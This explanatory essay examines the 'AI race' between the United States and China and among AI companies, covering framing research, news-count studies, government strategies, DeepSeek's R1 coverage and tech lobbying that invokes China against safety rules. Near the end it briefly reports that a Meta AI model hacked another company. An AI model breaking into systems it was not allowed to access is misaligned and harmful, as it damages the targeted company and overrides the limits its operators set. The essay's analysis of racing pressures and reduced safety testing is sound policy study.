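# The "AI race" between states and technology companies: how the idea is made and what it does to caution

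## What is meant by an AI race, and who is said to be in it

The "AI race" is a name for the competition to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence. Politicians, journalists and executives usually mean a contest between the United States and China, carried out mostly by private companies. The name became common after 2017 and has since entered official policy. The AI Action Plan that the White House released in July 2025 is titled "Winning the Race" and makes "dominance in this global race" its main goal. The American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the race has no finish line, and that treating AI as a race gives companies and governments a reason to neglect safety.

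People use "AI race" to mean real competition, the belief that there is a race, and the public use of race language. These do not always occur together. OpenAI and Google would compete for customers even if China had no AI industry. An official may sincerely believe in a race with another government that is not racing. A lobbyist may warn of losing to China because the warning is effective, whether or not they believe it. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, allows that some advocates are true believers with legitimate concerns, while others want contracts, lighter regulation or a return on their investments.

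### Framing, and kinds of contest

Race framing describes AI development as a contest with a finish line, a winner and a penalty for coming second. Framing an issue means presenting it so that some aspects stand out and suggest a particular problem, cause and remedy. Suppose a company is about to release a new AI model. Describing the model as a consumer product raises questions about testing and liability, while describing it as a step in a race with China suggests that delay is the problem, regulation is a likely cause and speed is the remedy.

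Many kinds of competition lack some of those features. In an innovation race, companies or countries compete to develop and sell a technology first, and several of them can gain. In an arms race, rival states build up their military power in response to each other.

| Kind of contest | Is there a finish line? | Does the winner take all? | Does the loser suffer harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary competition | No | No; rivals share the market and change places | Lost sales, usually recoverable |
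| Innovation race | Sometimes, such as a first working product or a patent | Rarely | Usually little; latecomers can copy, and buyers gain |
| Arms race | No; each build-up prompts another | Only if one side can disarm the other | Yes: less security, and perhaps coercion or war |
| Race to human-level AI, as its advocates describe it | Yes | Yes | Yes, perhaps for good |

The dispute is over the last row. The American plan promises that the United States will win the AI race as it won the space race. The space race ended with a flag on the Moon, but Arbel and Tokson see no comparable end in AI, where military capabilities keep accumulating. The comparison also implies a loser. *Against the new space race* criticises rhetoric in which one country wins and reaps the major benefits while others stay behind.

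Whether a winner could take all depends on how long a lead lasts. The EA Forum's reference entry *AI race* defines an AI race as one in which the first team gets all or most of the benefits. Arbel and Tokson think leads in AI disappear too quickly for that. Researchers publish their methods and change employers. A company can also train its model on the outputs of a rival's, a technique called distillation. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, says three Chinese firms distilled its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Secrecy gives only limited protection, because a release shows competitors that an approach works. OpenAI disclosed little about how it built o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, but four months after o1's release in September 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of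 the same kind.

Arbel and Tokson name two technologies whose leaders have stayed ahead for decades: stealth aircraft, and the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits on chips. Those leads rest on factories, capital and manufacturing know-how, which rivals cannot download. *The Great AI Game*, a July 2026 paper from oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, takes the opposite view of AI. It describes the contest between the United States and China as "genuinely first-past-the-post" and argues that frontier models, computing power and talent matter most. The disagreement is partly about which asset one has in mind. Algorithms spread much faster than chip factories, so a country could lose its lead in algorithms while keeping its lead in chips.

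The harm in coming second varies too, even with weapons. An essay published in January 2026 by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, uses the example of the atomic bomb. Who built it first mattered enormously in the Second World War, but it is much less clear that coming second, third or fourth made such a difference in the Cold War. By that reasoning, anyone who calls AI a race needs to believe that AI will be a weapon that surpasses nuclear ones and that the two powers are already in a struggle for survival.

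"Arms race" is an awkward label for most AI development. Defense One (2018), an American news site on military affairs, said that private companies were the main drivers of AI and that their work was open and collaborative, which made traditional arms control unlikely to succeed. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the defence analyst Paul Scharre wrote that there is no AI arms race, though military competition in AI still carries risks. People who agree that there is a race may disagree about the prize. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes a military victory from an economic one, which would be more like securing oil than building nuclear weapons. A government that expects a war fought with AI therefore has reason to keep its best chips and models at home, while one that wants economic supremacy may prefer to sell them as widely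 as it can.

### AGI, superintelligence and a decisive lead

The proposed finish line is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual tasks at least as well as capable humans, but writers differ on how capable it must be. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, require human-level performance in "a wide variety of cognitive tasks". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, require performance at the level of the most competent humans in most cognitive tasks. A developer could meet the first standard years before the second. Rendall and colleagues mention that a few writers believe AGI has already arrived. If those writers are right, reaching AGI has not so far produced a winner-takes-all outcome.

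Superintelligence, a later stage, is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for what its first owner might gain, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, which quotes his phrase "complete world domination", notes that people who favour racing seldom use the term. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has instead written of "robust military superiority".

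The argument that AGI could lead to domination starts from the idea that once AI can do AI research, each generation of systems helps build the next and progress speeds up, possibly to the point that theorists call an intelligence explosion. A short lead in time then becomes a large lead in capability. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast of a century's worth of technological progress in a decade; at that rate, a country six months ahead would be five years ahead at the earlier rate of progress. The leader might use such a gap to cancel an enemy's nuclear deterrent, either by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers or by building a missile defence that lets nothing through.

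Critics dispute several steps in this chain. Arbel and Tokson doubt that the explosion would happen, since returns to research usually diminish and hardware and electricity would still limit the pace. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Others expect spies to pass the advance to a rival country before it could be used. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not automatically give the United States supremacy, because that depends on the gap in capabilities. A China that always stayed close behind would be unlikely to lose its place as a great power.

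Some definitions of racing include carelessness about safety. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines racing as pouring resources into AI development and giving safety concerns a lower priority, in order to be first. This fairly describes a policy the paper opposes. But developers might compete to be first, with something to lose by coming second, and still take care. The definition of racing should therefore leave open whether competition makes developers careless, and by how much.

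In the talk *AGI*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), a Cambridge researcher on the risks of AI, described AI at the time as many competitions for talent, industry, new markets and military uses, with different and changing leaders. He then asked whether a race to AGI might work differently, with no room for many winners. Such a race could begin long before AGI exists, once people believed it was imminent.

### How the idea took shape, 2016 to 2018

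In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google-owned DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at the board game Go. South Korea and Japan soon started large investment programmes, which Everitt and colleagues attribute to AlphaGo's victory and to China's activities. The Obama administration began consultations on a US federal AI policy the same year. In May 2017 a newer version of AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in Wuzhen, China.

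Two months later, in July 2017, China's State Council issued its New Generation AI Development Plan, with the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The plan aimed to build the country's "first-mover advantage", a phrase Ó hÉigeartaigh later quoted on the opening slide of his talk. It also aimed for a "safer, more comfortable and convenient society", a goal that involves no rival. According to Transformer, American technology and defence circles noticed the plan at once. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race.

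In September 2017 the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, said of AI, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." The remark is widely quoted, but often without what came just before it. *A Theory of International AI Coordination* opens with the longer passage, in which Putin spoke of "colossal opportunities, but also threats that are difficult to predict". That same month Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that national competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. *Killer Apps* (2019), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS, reported that by April of that year Putin's view had become commonplace in the world's capitals and more than a dozen governments had announced national AI initiatives.

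The Chinese government also selected companies that came to be seen as competitors in the race. In November 2017 its Ministry of Science and Technology chose Baidu to lead a national platform for self-driving cars, Alibaba one for city management, Tencent one for medical imaging and iFlytek one for speech recognition. Foreign commentators called them national AI champions. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent were private companies with shareholders around the world, and they competed with one another, though the term makes them sound like parts of the state.

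### The companies on each side

Google and Facebook became the natural American counterparts to China's big internet companies. At that time, an advantage in machine learning came from having large stores of data, many computers and a share of a small pool of researchers, and the big internet companies had all three. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a survey report from January 2019, listed Google, Facebook and Amazon as the largest American technology companies in AI and Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu as the largest Chinese ones. Their businesses also matched, with Google and Baidu running search engines, Facebook and Tencent social networks, and Amazon and Alibaba online shops.

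Pairing the United States with China made the two look more equal than they were. GovAI reported that 34% of the people who presented papers at one leading AI conference in 2017 had an American affiliation and 23% a Chinese one. The United States had 42% of the world's AI companies and China 23%. These figures count people and companies but don't measure how good their systems were. GovAI also cited a study by Jeffrey Ding, a scholar of Chinese AI, that put China's AI capability at about half of America's.

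The list soon changed. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google, as Arbel and Tokson recount. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and some of its researchers, alarmed at the company's pace, left to found Anthropic. In China, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI joined the older companies. Three of these four newer companies did not exist in 2018, and no ministry had picked any of the four as a champion in 2017. Google and Alibaba are still competing, but a race in which newcomers keep catching the leaders looks more like Ó hÉigeartaigh's many competitions than a sprint that one company can win for good.

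The newer roster also makes it harder to say who is racing whom. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) treats the military arms race and the corporate race separately, each with its own pressures. A 2026 working paper from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, likewise describes two "barely controlled" races, one between the superpowers and one among about five companies, though the number could be "perhaps just two" or as many as a dozen. OpenAI's nearest rival may well be Anthropic or Google, which are a few miles away and subject to the same laws. If OpenAI skips a test because it fears that rival, the decision has little to do with beating China.

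### Race talk and real races

Ó hÉigeartaigh and the philosopher Stephen Cave were among the first to examine race language as a possible danger in itself. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), which they drafted within three months of Putin's remark, they assessed the risks of the race narrative alongside those of an actual race. They acknowledged that the narrative had some basis, since companies were competing for scarce researchers and China had announced ambitious goals. The dangers they considered included an incentive to cut corners on safety and governance, and a greater chance of conflict. They also looked for other ways to describe the rush to powerful AI that might encourage collaboration.

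Talk of an AI race could do harm even if nobody were racing. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which draws on Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, warns that people who think in terms of a race may come to see ethical considerations as obstacles and drop them from research. Transformer gives a small example from a Shanghai conference in the summer of 2025, held just as the American plan came out. One Chinese participant said the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

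Talk of a race may also start one. A government that believes it is behind spends more; its rival sees the spending, takes it for hostile intent and spends more in turn. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, and Arbel and Tokson argue that race language can create one. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports a similar argument from contributors to a collection of Cambridge essays, who say that the accuracy of the framing matters less than its power to become self-fulfilling. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it.

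A real race could be dangerous even if no one talked about it. Two companies that never mention China or each other may still shorten their tests because each fears the other will release first.

Each of these claims needs a different kind of evidence. To find out what race language does by itself, researchers have to change the words while the competition stays the same, for example by showing people different articles about the same policy. To show that talk started a race, they need to know who spoke, who then spent more, and whether the other side was responding to that or following its own plans. To measure the effects of real competition, researchers have to change the rivalry while keeping the words the same. Mathematical models and laboratory games can do this cleanly, but in settings far simpler than an AI company.

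The motives behind actual decisions are the hardest to identify. Suppose an American developer cuts its safety testing short a week after a Chinese company releases a strong model. It may have feared losing customers to that company or to an American one. Its managers may have believed that the country's future was at stake. Or they may have wanted to release early anyway and used Chinese competition as a respectable reason. An outsider probably couldn't tell which motive was behind the decision, because the release date would be the same in each case and the press statement very likely would be too.

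## Studies of news and policy texts: how the race idea spread

Talk of an AI race leaves a written record, so researchers can study it more easily than private beliefs or the competition itself. They have counted mentions of the race in news archives, compared government strategies and followed what people in two countries wrote about one Chinese AI model.

### Counting race language in the news, 2012 to 2020

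*Mainframes* (2020), a study by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology, searched more than 4,000 English-language articles that Reuters, Defense One and the journal *Foreign Affairs* published between 2012 and 2019. It looked for a "competition" frame, defined as any description of AI development as a race between two or more actors, whether governments or companies. Phrases that counted included "arms race", "Sputnik moment", "battle for talent" and "AI rivalry". This definition is broad, since two companies can compete for the same engineers without a finish line or a single winner.

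CSET also recorded why writers used the frame. Most used it to explain the state of the world. Others used it to motivate a change or to criticise the frame itself, and these articles made up a growing share over the years. Motivation and critique were more common in Defense One, which prints opinion and analysis as well as news, than in Reuters. The Americans most often linked with motivational uses were from the technology sector, the Senate and the Defense Department. Abroad, the French and Russian governments stood out. Sorting by purpose matters because an article headed "AI is not an arms race" contains the same key words as one calling for a bigger defence budget.

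A year later, in *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) extended the search to 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They compared the competition frame with three others: "Killer Robots", about weapons that select targets without human supervision; "World Without Work", about AI replacing human labour; and "Economic Gold Rush", about AI creating massive wealth.

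| Frame | Occurrences, 2012–2020 | Occurrences in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 | Year its share peaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% | 2015 |
| World Without Work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% | 2015 |
| Economic Gold Rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% | 2018 |
| Killer Robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% | 2015 |

Competition was the most common of the four frames, but only 2.6% of the AI articles contained any of them. Many of the other articles were plain financial reporting or advertised a product.

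The number of articles with race language rose mainly because the news covered AI more. The 2020 figures imply roughly 56,000 AI articles that year, about 45% of the nine-year total. By then, the share using the competition frame had levelled out below its 2015 peak. Some of the extra articles may have come from outlets that entered the database late. The researchers did not adjust for this, but they report that their conclusions hold either way.

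That peak came a year before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and two years before China published its plan, so by this measure neither event raised race language's share of AI news above its earlier peak. The events may have changed which competitors journalists wrote about. The competition frame covers Google against Facebook as well as America against China, so the count would stay the same if journalists switched from one pairing to the other.

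Imbrie and colleagues noticed that specialist foreign-policy outlets moved away from the race frame after 2015, while general outlets kept using it. They suggest that earlier, harder talk among specialists may have encouraged the wider public to see AI as a competition. The timing fits, but they did not trace any phrases from the specialist outlets to the general ones.

Keyword searches also make mistakes. This one looked for terms such as "rivalry", "battle" and "strategic advantage" within 20 characters of a mention of AI, a gap of three or four words. To check for misses, the researchers sampled 250 articles in which the search had found no frame, and six of them did use one. They regarded six as few, but the same rate across all of the some 122,000 such articles would mean nearly 3,000 misses, almost as many as the 3,207 articles the search found. Because the sample was so small, the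 true number could be much lower or higher.

A keyword search can also group texts that have little in common. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, who felt he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make AI run efficiently on chips, and expects AI to do this as well as he does within a year. He reasoned that if he stopped, other companies' models would end his career anyway. A keyword search would group his post with a general's speech about the Chinese military, although he was writing about rival companies and his own job.

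*Contending Frames* found 1,702 occurrences of the competition frame in its news database, of which 509 (30%) were in organisations' own press releases, distributed by PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire. These services carried about 43% of all the AI articles, however, so press releases used the frame less often than journalism did. The frame appeared in about 1% of AI items at PR Newswire and nearly 3% at *The New York Times*, which used the Killer Robots frame even more. The database did not include *The Wall Street Journal* or *The Washington Post*, and Imbrie and colleagues advise caution in generalising from the outlets it did include.

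### Reading the language closely, 2017 to 2023

Kerry McInerney's *Yellow Techno-Peril* (*Big Data & Society*, 2024) traces arms race rhetoric from 2017 to 2023 by reading articles closely instead of counting them. McInerney set up eight daily Google alerts, on topics such as "AI arms race" and "China US tech competition", and selected the relevant articles, mainly from American media.

*Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*, a timeline by the AI Now Institute, begins in November 2017 with a prediction by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, that China would be better at AI than the United States by 2025. Nine months later the United States set up a National Security Commission on AI with Schmidt as its chair. In its final report in 2021, the commission wrote that the country "must win the AI competition".

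McInerney argues that the language moved from technology leaders to politicians and national bodies. Schmidt's career is better evidence for this than a word count, because he took the same concern from a conference speech into a government commission. He did not invent the concern, though, since Putin had made his remark about ruling the world two months before the speech, and China's plan was four months old by then.

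McInerney argues mainly that the rhetoric is racial. Some of it presents the contest as a clash of civilisations. One American journalist traced China's supposed advantage in AI to Confucius, and in 2023 an American general said that his "Judeo-Christian society" had a moral compass and that not everybody did. Other articles revive an older fear of Asian domination, which Americans directed at Japan in the 1980s. Japan was then a democracy and an American ally, so its politics can hardly explain the hostility.

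This affects caution because a safety agreement looks pointless if people believe the other side's culture makes it untrustworthy. McInerney accepts that criticism of China's authoritarian government and state violence is legitimate, but objects to turning it into a judgement on a people. The method limits what one can conclude. Articles collected through alerts for "AI arms race" can be used to study what such articles contain, but not how common they are.

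### What government strategies describe

The German political scientists Diehl and Lambach observed in *(K)ein „AI Arms Race“?* (2022) that the story of an AI arms race persisted even though the competition was not a classic arms race. In 2025, they published a comparison of 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union with Stefka Schmid and Christian Reuter. *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* (the dangerous image of the "AI arms race"), by Schmid, Diehl and Reuter, summarises the findings on four dimensions.

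The first is the payoff, or who gains and who loses. In an arms race one side's gain is the other's loss, but the papers alternated between that view and the hope that everyone could gain. American documents stressed leadership and relative advantage. European ones promoted cooperation and fair competition, but also promised a response if others threatened European values. Chinese policy rewarded early investment, which makes sense if moving first brings a lasting advantage.

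The second dimension is who takes part. In an arms race, states act as single units, but these governments described themselves as steering networks of companies, universities and agencies. The United States credited its free market. China connected ministries, provinces and leading companies. The EU wanted all parties involved and put more weight on regulation and liability.

The third dimension is motives, and the papers mixed security with economic growth and national status. The last dimension is what kind of technology AI is supposed to be. For an arms race it would have to be a weapon, and the papers occasionally described it that way; one Chinese document mentioned "killer bees". Far more often they presented AI as a key technology for growth in the United States, economic transformation in China and social change in the EU.

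Schmid and colleagues call this mixture a "geopolitical innovation race", in which networks of companies, states and research institutions both compete for technological supremacy and cooperate. Schmid and Reuter's research group in Darmstadt, PEASEC, is less hopeful about cooperation in its notice *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, which says that opportunities to cooperate across borders exist but governments rarely use them.

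The new term is more accurate than "arms race", but governments write strategy papers to impress as well as to inform, and a ministry can write about growth while it pays for weapons. The papers that the summary cites date from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT. A plan called "Winning the Race" would probably fit the term "arms race" better than they do. Schmid and colleagues advise politicians to avoid the arms race metaphor because it risks escalation. That may be right, but 34 strategy papers cannot show it, since they do not record how rival governments responded to them.

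### DeepSeek and the "Sputnik moment"

*The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares four sets of writing about DeepSeek from the months after it released R1 in January 2025: US government texts, Chinese state media, posts on the American discussion site Reddit, and posts on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu.

Within days Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, told the Senate that people were calling R1 AI's "Sputnik moment". The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik 1 in 1957, and many Americans took it as proof that their country was falling behind. Calling something a Sputnik moment therefore implies that a rival has pulled ahead and that the country should respond. Povolny (2025), in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*, found Cold War comparisons throughout American technology circles that month.

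McInerney notes that journalists had already repeatedly described AlphaGo's 2017 win over Ke Jie as China's own Sputnik moment. The label has now been applied to each country in response to an advance by the other. McInerney also cites Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, who argue that the American nuclear build-up rested largely on mistaken beliefs that first Nazi Germany and then the Soviet Union had taken the lead.

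China's state news agency, Xinhua, celebrated R1 as an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China in the lead, with the United States following. Liu and Widder show how far the accounts diverged by tracing the Nvidia H800 chip, on which DeepSeek trained its model, through all four sets of texts. Nvidia had reduced the specifications so it could sell the chip in China under US export controls (government limits on selling goods abroad).

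US officials treated chips as a chokepoint that export controls had not fully closed. A House committee accused Nvidia of designing chips "while skirting US export controls" and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. Xinhua's website presented the controls as a failed blockade. One article described them as an attempt to strangle Chinese industry and argued that sanctions only forced Chinese companies to innovate by themselves.

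Engineers on Zhihu cheered DeepSeek too, but pointed out that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Reddit users connected the chips with Nvidia's share price. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value on 27 January 2025 because investors feared that efficient models would need fewer chips.

### Does race talk cause the race?

Liu and Widder argue more broadly from this comparison that people use claims about an AI race to authorise spending, restrictions and new institutions. People then cite these as proof that there is a race, and the cycle starts again. Liu and Widder call this "discursive-material articulation", meaning that talk and physical things keep shaping each other.

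Export controls are their clearest example. The controls led Nvidia to make a weaker chip, a Chinese laboratory did well with it, and American officials took the result as a reason for more controls. Data centres are another example. Investors and planners believed that better AI requires ever more computing power, so they paid for data centres, and the existence of those data centres then seemed to confirm the belief. DeepSeek's R1 model ought to have weakened that belief, since DeepSeek needed a small fraction of the computing power that people assumed its American rivals used. US officials concluded instead that efficient Chinese models made energy supplies and faster construction more urgent.

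The four readings are good evidence that the facts about the chip did not determine how people interpreted them. Washington and Xinhua drew opposite conclusions from the same hardware, and each conclusion suited a policy or grievance that predated R1.

The loop also requires race claims to produce spending or controls that would not otherwise have happened. Liu and Widder's article contains no comparison that could show this. A member of Congress who wanted tighter controls before R1 would still have wanted them afterwards, however people described R1. A government may also want controls for reasons unrelated to a race, such as keeping advanced chips from a rival's army. The House committee's report shows officials using R1 to justify controls, but officials can justify a decision they have already made.

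The data-centre example is even harder to attribute to race talk, because companies also build data centres to serve paying customers. The share-price fall also fits poorly with that explanation. If investors had expected race talk to drive spending, they should have expected a Sputnik moment to bring Nvidia more orders, but they sold its shares. One day's trading proves little, but on that day investors were thinking about how many chips a model needs.

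Similar language can arise in two countries independently. American officials and Chinese state media each had to explain the same startling event to people at home, and both could present it as national rivalry without responding to the other. A Chinese budget that cited an American speech would be better evidence that the two countries were responding to each other. It would also help to know whom the writers were addressing. Lupano's *Narrating DeepSeek to the Self and the Other* examines this by comparing coverage of DeepSeek on the Chinese website of the *People's Daily* and its Italian-language counterpart.

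Liu and Widder also claim that technology enthusiasts in both countries see through the race. The posts about the chip support only a weaker claim, because a Reddit user who watches Nvidia's shares may not care who wins, and an engineer who regrets China's dependence on CUDA may care a great deal. Opinion also varies within Reddit. Patel, Sharma and colleagues (2026) analysed the site's DeepSeek forum and found that discussion there reflected tensions over openness, trust and legitimacy.

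### Horse race journalism

Liu and Widder observe that every major Chinese release since R1, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026, has led people in Washington and Silicon Valley to ask who is winning. In an essay, Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) asks why the arms race metaphor persists when AI is obviously a general-purpose technology, like electricity or telecommunications. The metaphor may persist partly because journalists already know how to write about races.

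In *Jockeying for attention* (2024), written for the Reynolds Journalism Institute, Andy Lee Roth and Shealeigh Voitl compare news coverage of AI to horse-race coverage of elections, which concentrates on who is ahead. Scholars have found that horse-race coverage can increase distrust of politicians and the news, lead to inaccurate reporting of polls and leave the public uninformed. It also tends to exaggerate the leader's strengths and the weaknesses of whoever is behind. Roth and Voitl see the same tendency in a *Wall Street Journal* article on how Apple "fell behind in the AI arms race", which quoted a developer saying that Apple had not been first on anything since its voice assistant, Siri.

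The evidence of harm comes from elections, and Roth and Voitl offer no similar measurements for readers of AI news. In one respect the frame suits AI less well than politics, because an election has a finishing date and a winner. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, whom they quote, adds that AI, unlike a horse on a track, does not progress in a straight line. Reporters who assume the latest trend will continue can therefore make progress seem faster or slower than it is.

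Stories about an AI race can also warn about its effect on safety. Roth and Voitl themselves quote *Time* magazine's report that, as competition grew, research on keeping AI tools safe was "taking a back seat". Their advice to emphasise collaboration over competition is more doubtful, since a reporter who played down real competition would also mislead readers.

They borrow a better rule from the journalism professor Jay Rosen: "Not the odds, but the stakes". A reporter who followed it in January 2025 might have asked how DeepSeek had tested R1 before releasing it, and what the model would help a malicious user do. Neither question comes up in any of the four readings of the Nvidia chip.

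## The lobbying record: how technology companies use the race argument

American technology companies have warned officials about China since at least 2017, usually while asking for something. *When the Chips are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, traces what they said and what they wanted. Liu drew on the paper for the Transformer article about Silicon Valley and Washington, and discloses there who funds the journalism. Transformer's main funder is the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funds the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist. The foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million, has close links with Anthropic, and funded research centres that helped shape American controls on chip exports. It has therefore backed one side of a dispute that Liu covers, although Liu criticises that side too.

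### Early uses, 2017 to 2021

The earliest case in the article dates from 2017, when, according to *The New Yorker*, OpenAI's Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that his company would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the warning "was just being used as a sales pitch". That is one person's judgement of Altman's motives, but intelligence officials were unusually well placed to check whether such a project existed. The plan China published that July was far from a crash programme to build AGI.

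Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, used the argument defensively in April 2018, when he testified to the Senate about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. He called Chinese internet companies "a real strategic and competitive threat". He also said American companies needed room to innovate in areas such as face recognition, or "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". In the same answer he accepted that companies should get special consent for such sensitive features, so he was asking for lenient rules rather than none.

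A press photographer photographed the notes Zuckerberg had brought to the hearing. Under the question of whether to break up Facebook, they describe American technology companies as a key national asset and add that "break up strengthens Chinese companies". The notes are better evidence of the China argument's purpose than the testimony, because they show that Zuckerberg or his staff had prepared it to defend the company against a breakup. Two years earlier, he had been trying to win over the Chinese government, and had jogged through Tiananmen Square as part of that effort.

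The race argument gained official standing through the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt. Many of its members came from the industry. In its 2021 report, the commission called for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and closer ties between the military and commercial AI providers. It also called for tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment, which would cost American manufacturers sales, so not all of its recommendations served the industry's interests.

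The commission closed in October 2021. AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* recounts that Schmidt and Ylli Bajraktari, who had led it together, started a privately funded successor with the same goals that month. Other people carried the commission's ideas into government. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. Transformer cites a *WIRED* report that traced the key work on the restrictions to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, including Jason Matheny, who had also worked at the commission. CSET, the Georgetown centre that counted race language in the news, also received money from Open Philanthropy.

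### California's SB 1047, 2024

SB 1047 was the first American bill that would have required companies to test their powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their legislators and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen had already written in an essay against AI safety regulation that the greatest risk of AI was that China, rather than the West, would win global dominance.

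OpenAI opposed the bill too. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* points out that Altman told Congress regulation was "essential" only fifteen months before lobbying against what it calls a minor safety provision. After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

The legislature passed SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He did not mention China. He may still have had it in mind, but his published reasons more closely resemble other arguments opponents had made.

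### Advertisements, submissions and super PACs, 2025

Unlike Zuckerberg, who had wanted the government to leave Facebook alone, Scale AI and Palantir wanted it as a customer. Scale AI prepares training data for AI models and sells to the Pentagon. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, who ran the company, bought a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post*. It carried the words "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War" and a link to a letter with a five-point plan. Wang had earlier told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, a comparison that depends heavily on whether one counts private money. Scale had won a $249 million defence deal in 2022. Palantir, a data company that also pressed for a larger military AI budget to counter China, won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

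OpenAI made wider requests when the White House asked for comments on its planned AI Action Plan. According to Transformer, the company's submission mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every policy proposal. OpenAI asked for faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and fewer copyright restrictions on training data. On copyright, it argued that Chinese developers would train on whatever text they liked, so Americans who could not do the same would lose. The plan published in July addressed construction and government use but not copyright.

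By May 2025, senators from both parties were making the race argument themselves. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Senate hearing that month at which the Republican Ted Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Altman, a witness at the hearing, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

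Companies and their investors then used the argument in elections. A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched one called Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million. It supports candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta, Facebook's parent company, launched two more, one focused on AI policy in California and one supporting state candidates elsewhere who share its views. Meta also funded the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that ran Facebook and television advertisements about the race in 2025. The group's head argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American innovation and let China "surge ahead".

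State laws were a common target because states, unlike Congress, were passing AI laws. Voters who saw these advertisements would have learned about a contest with China, but perhaps nothing about the state bill the sponsor wanted to stop.

### Zuckerberg's essay, August 2026

On 10 August 2026 Zuckerberg published *The Future is for Everyone*, a 6,500-word essay on Meta's plans for superintelligence. Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that it came days after a Meta model had hacked another company. The essay's main theme is that superintelligence should be in everyone's hands, and Zuckerberg rejects the idea that the only safe path is "an extreme concentration of power". He told Axios, in *Zuckerberg* (2026), that he worried more about centralisation than about any of the specific risks others discuss.

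In the essay's passages on China, Zuckerberg makes more familiar requests. He warns that any policy that slows American releases "even by a month" could put the country's lead in AI at significant risk. Open Magazine's *Zuckerberg Warns China Could Overtake US in AI Race, Urges Faster Buildout* (2026) reports that he also wants power supplies and data centres built faster, and supports keeping chip export controls because they have slowed foreign laboratories.

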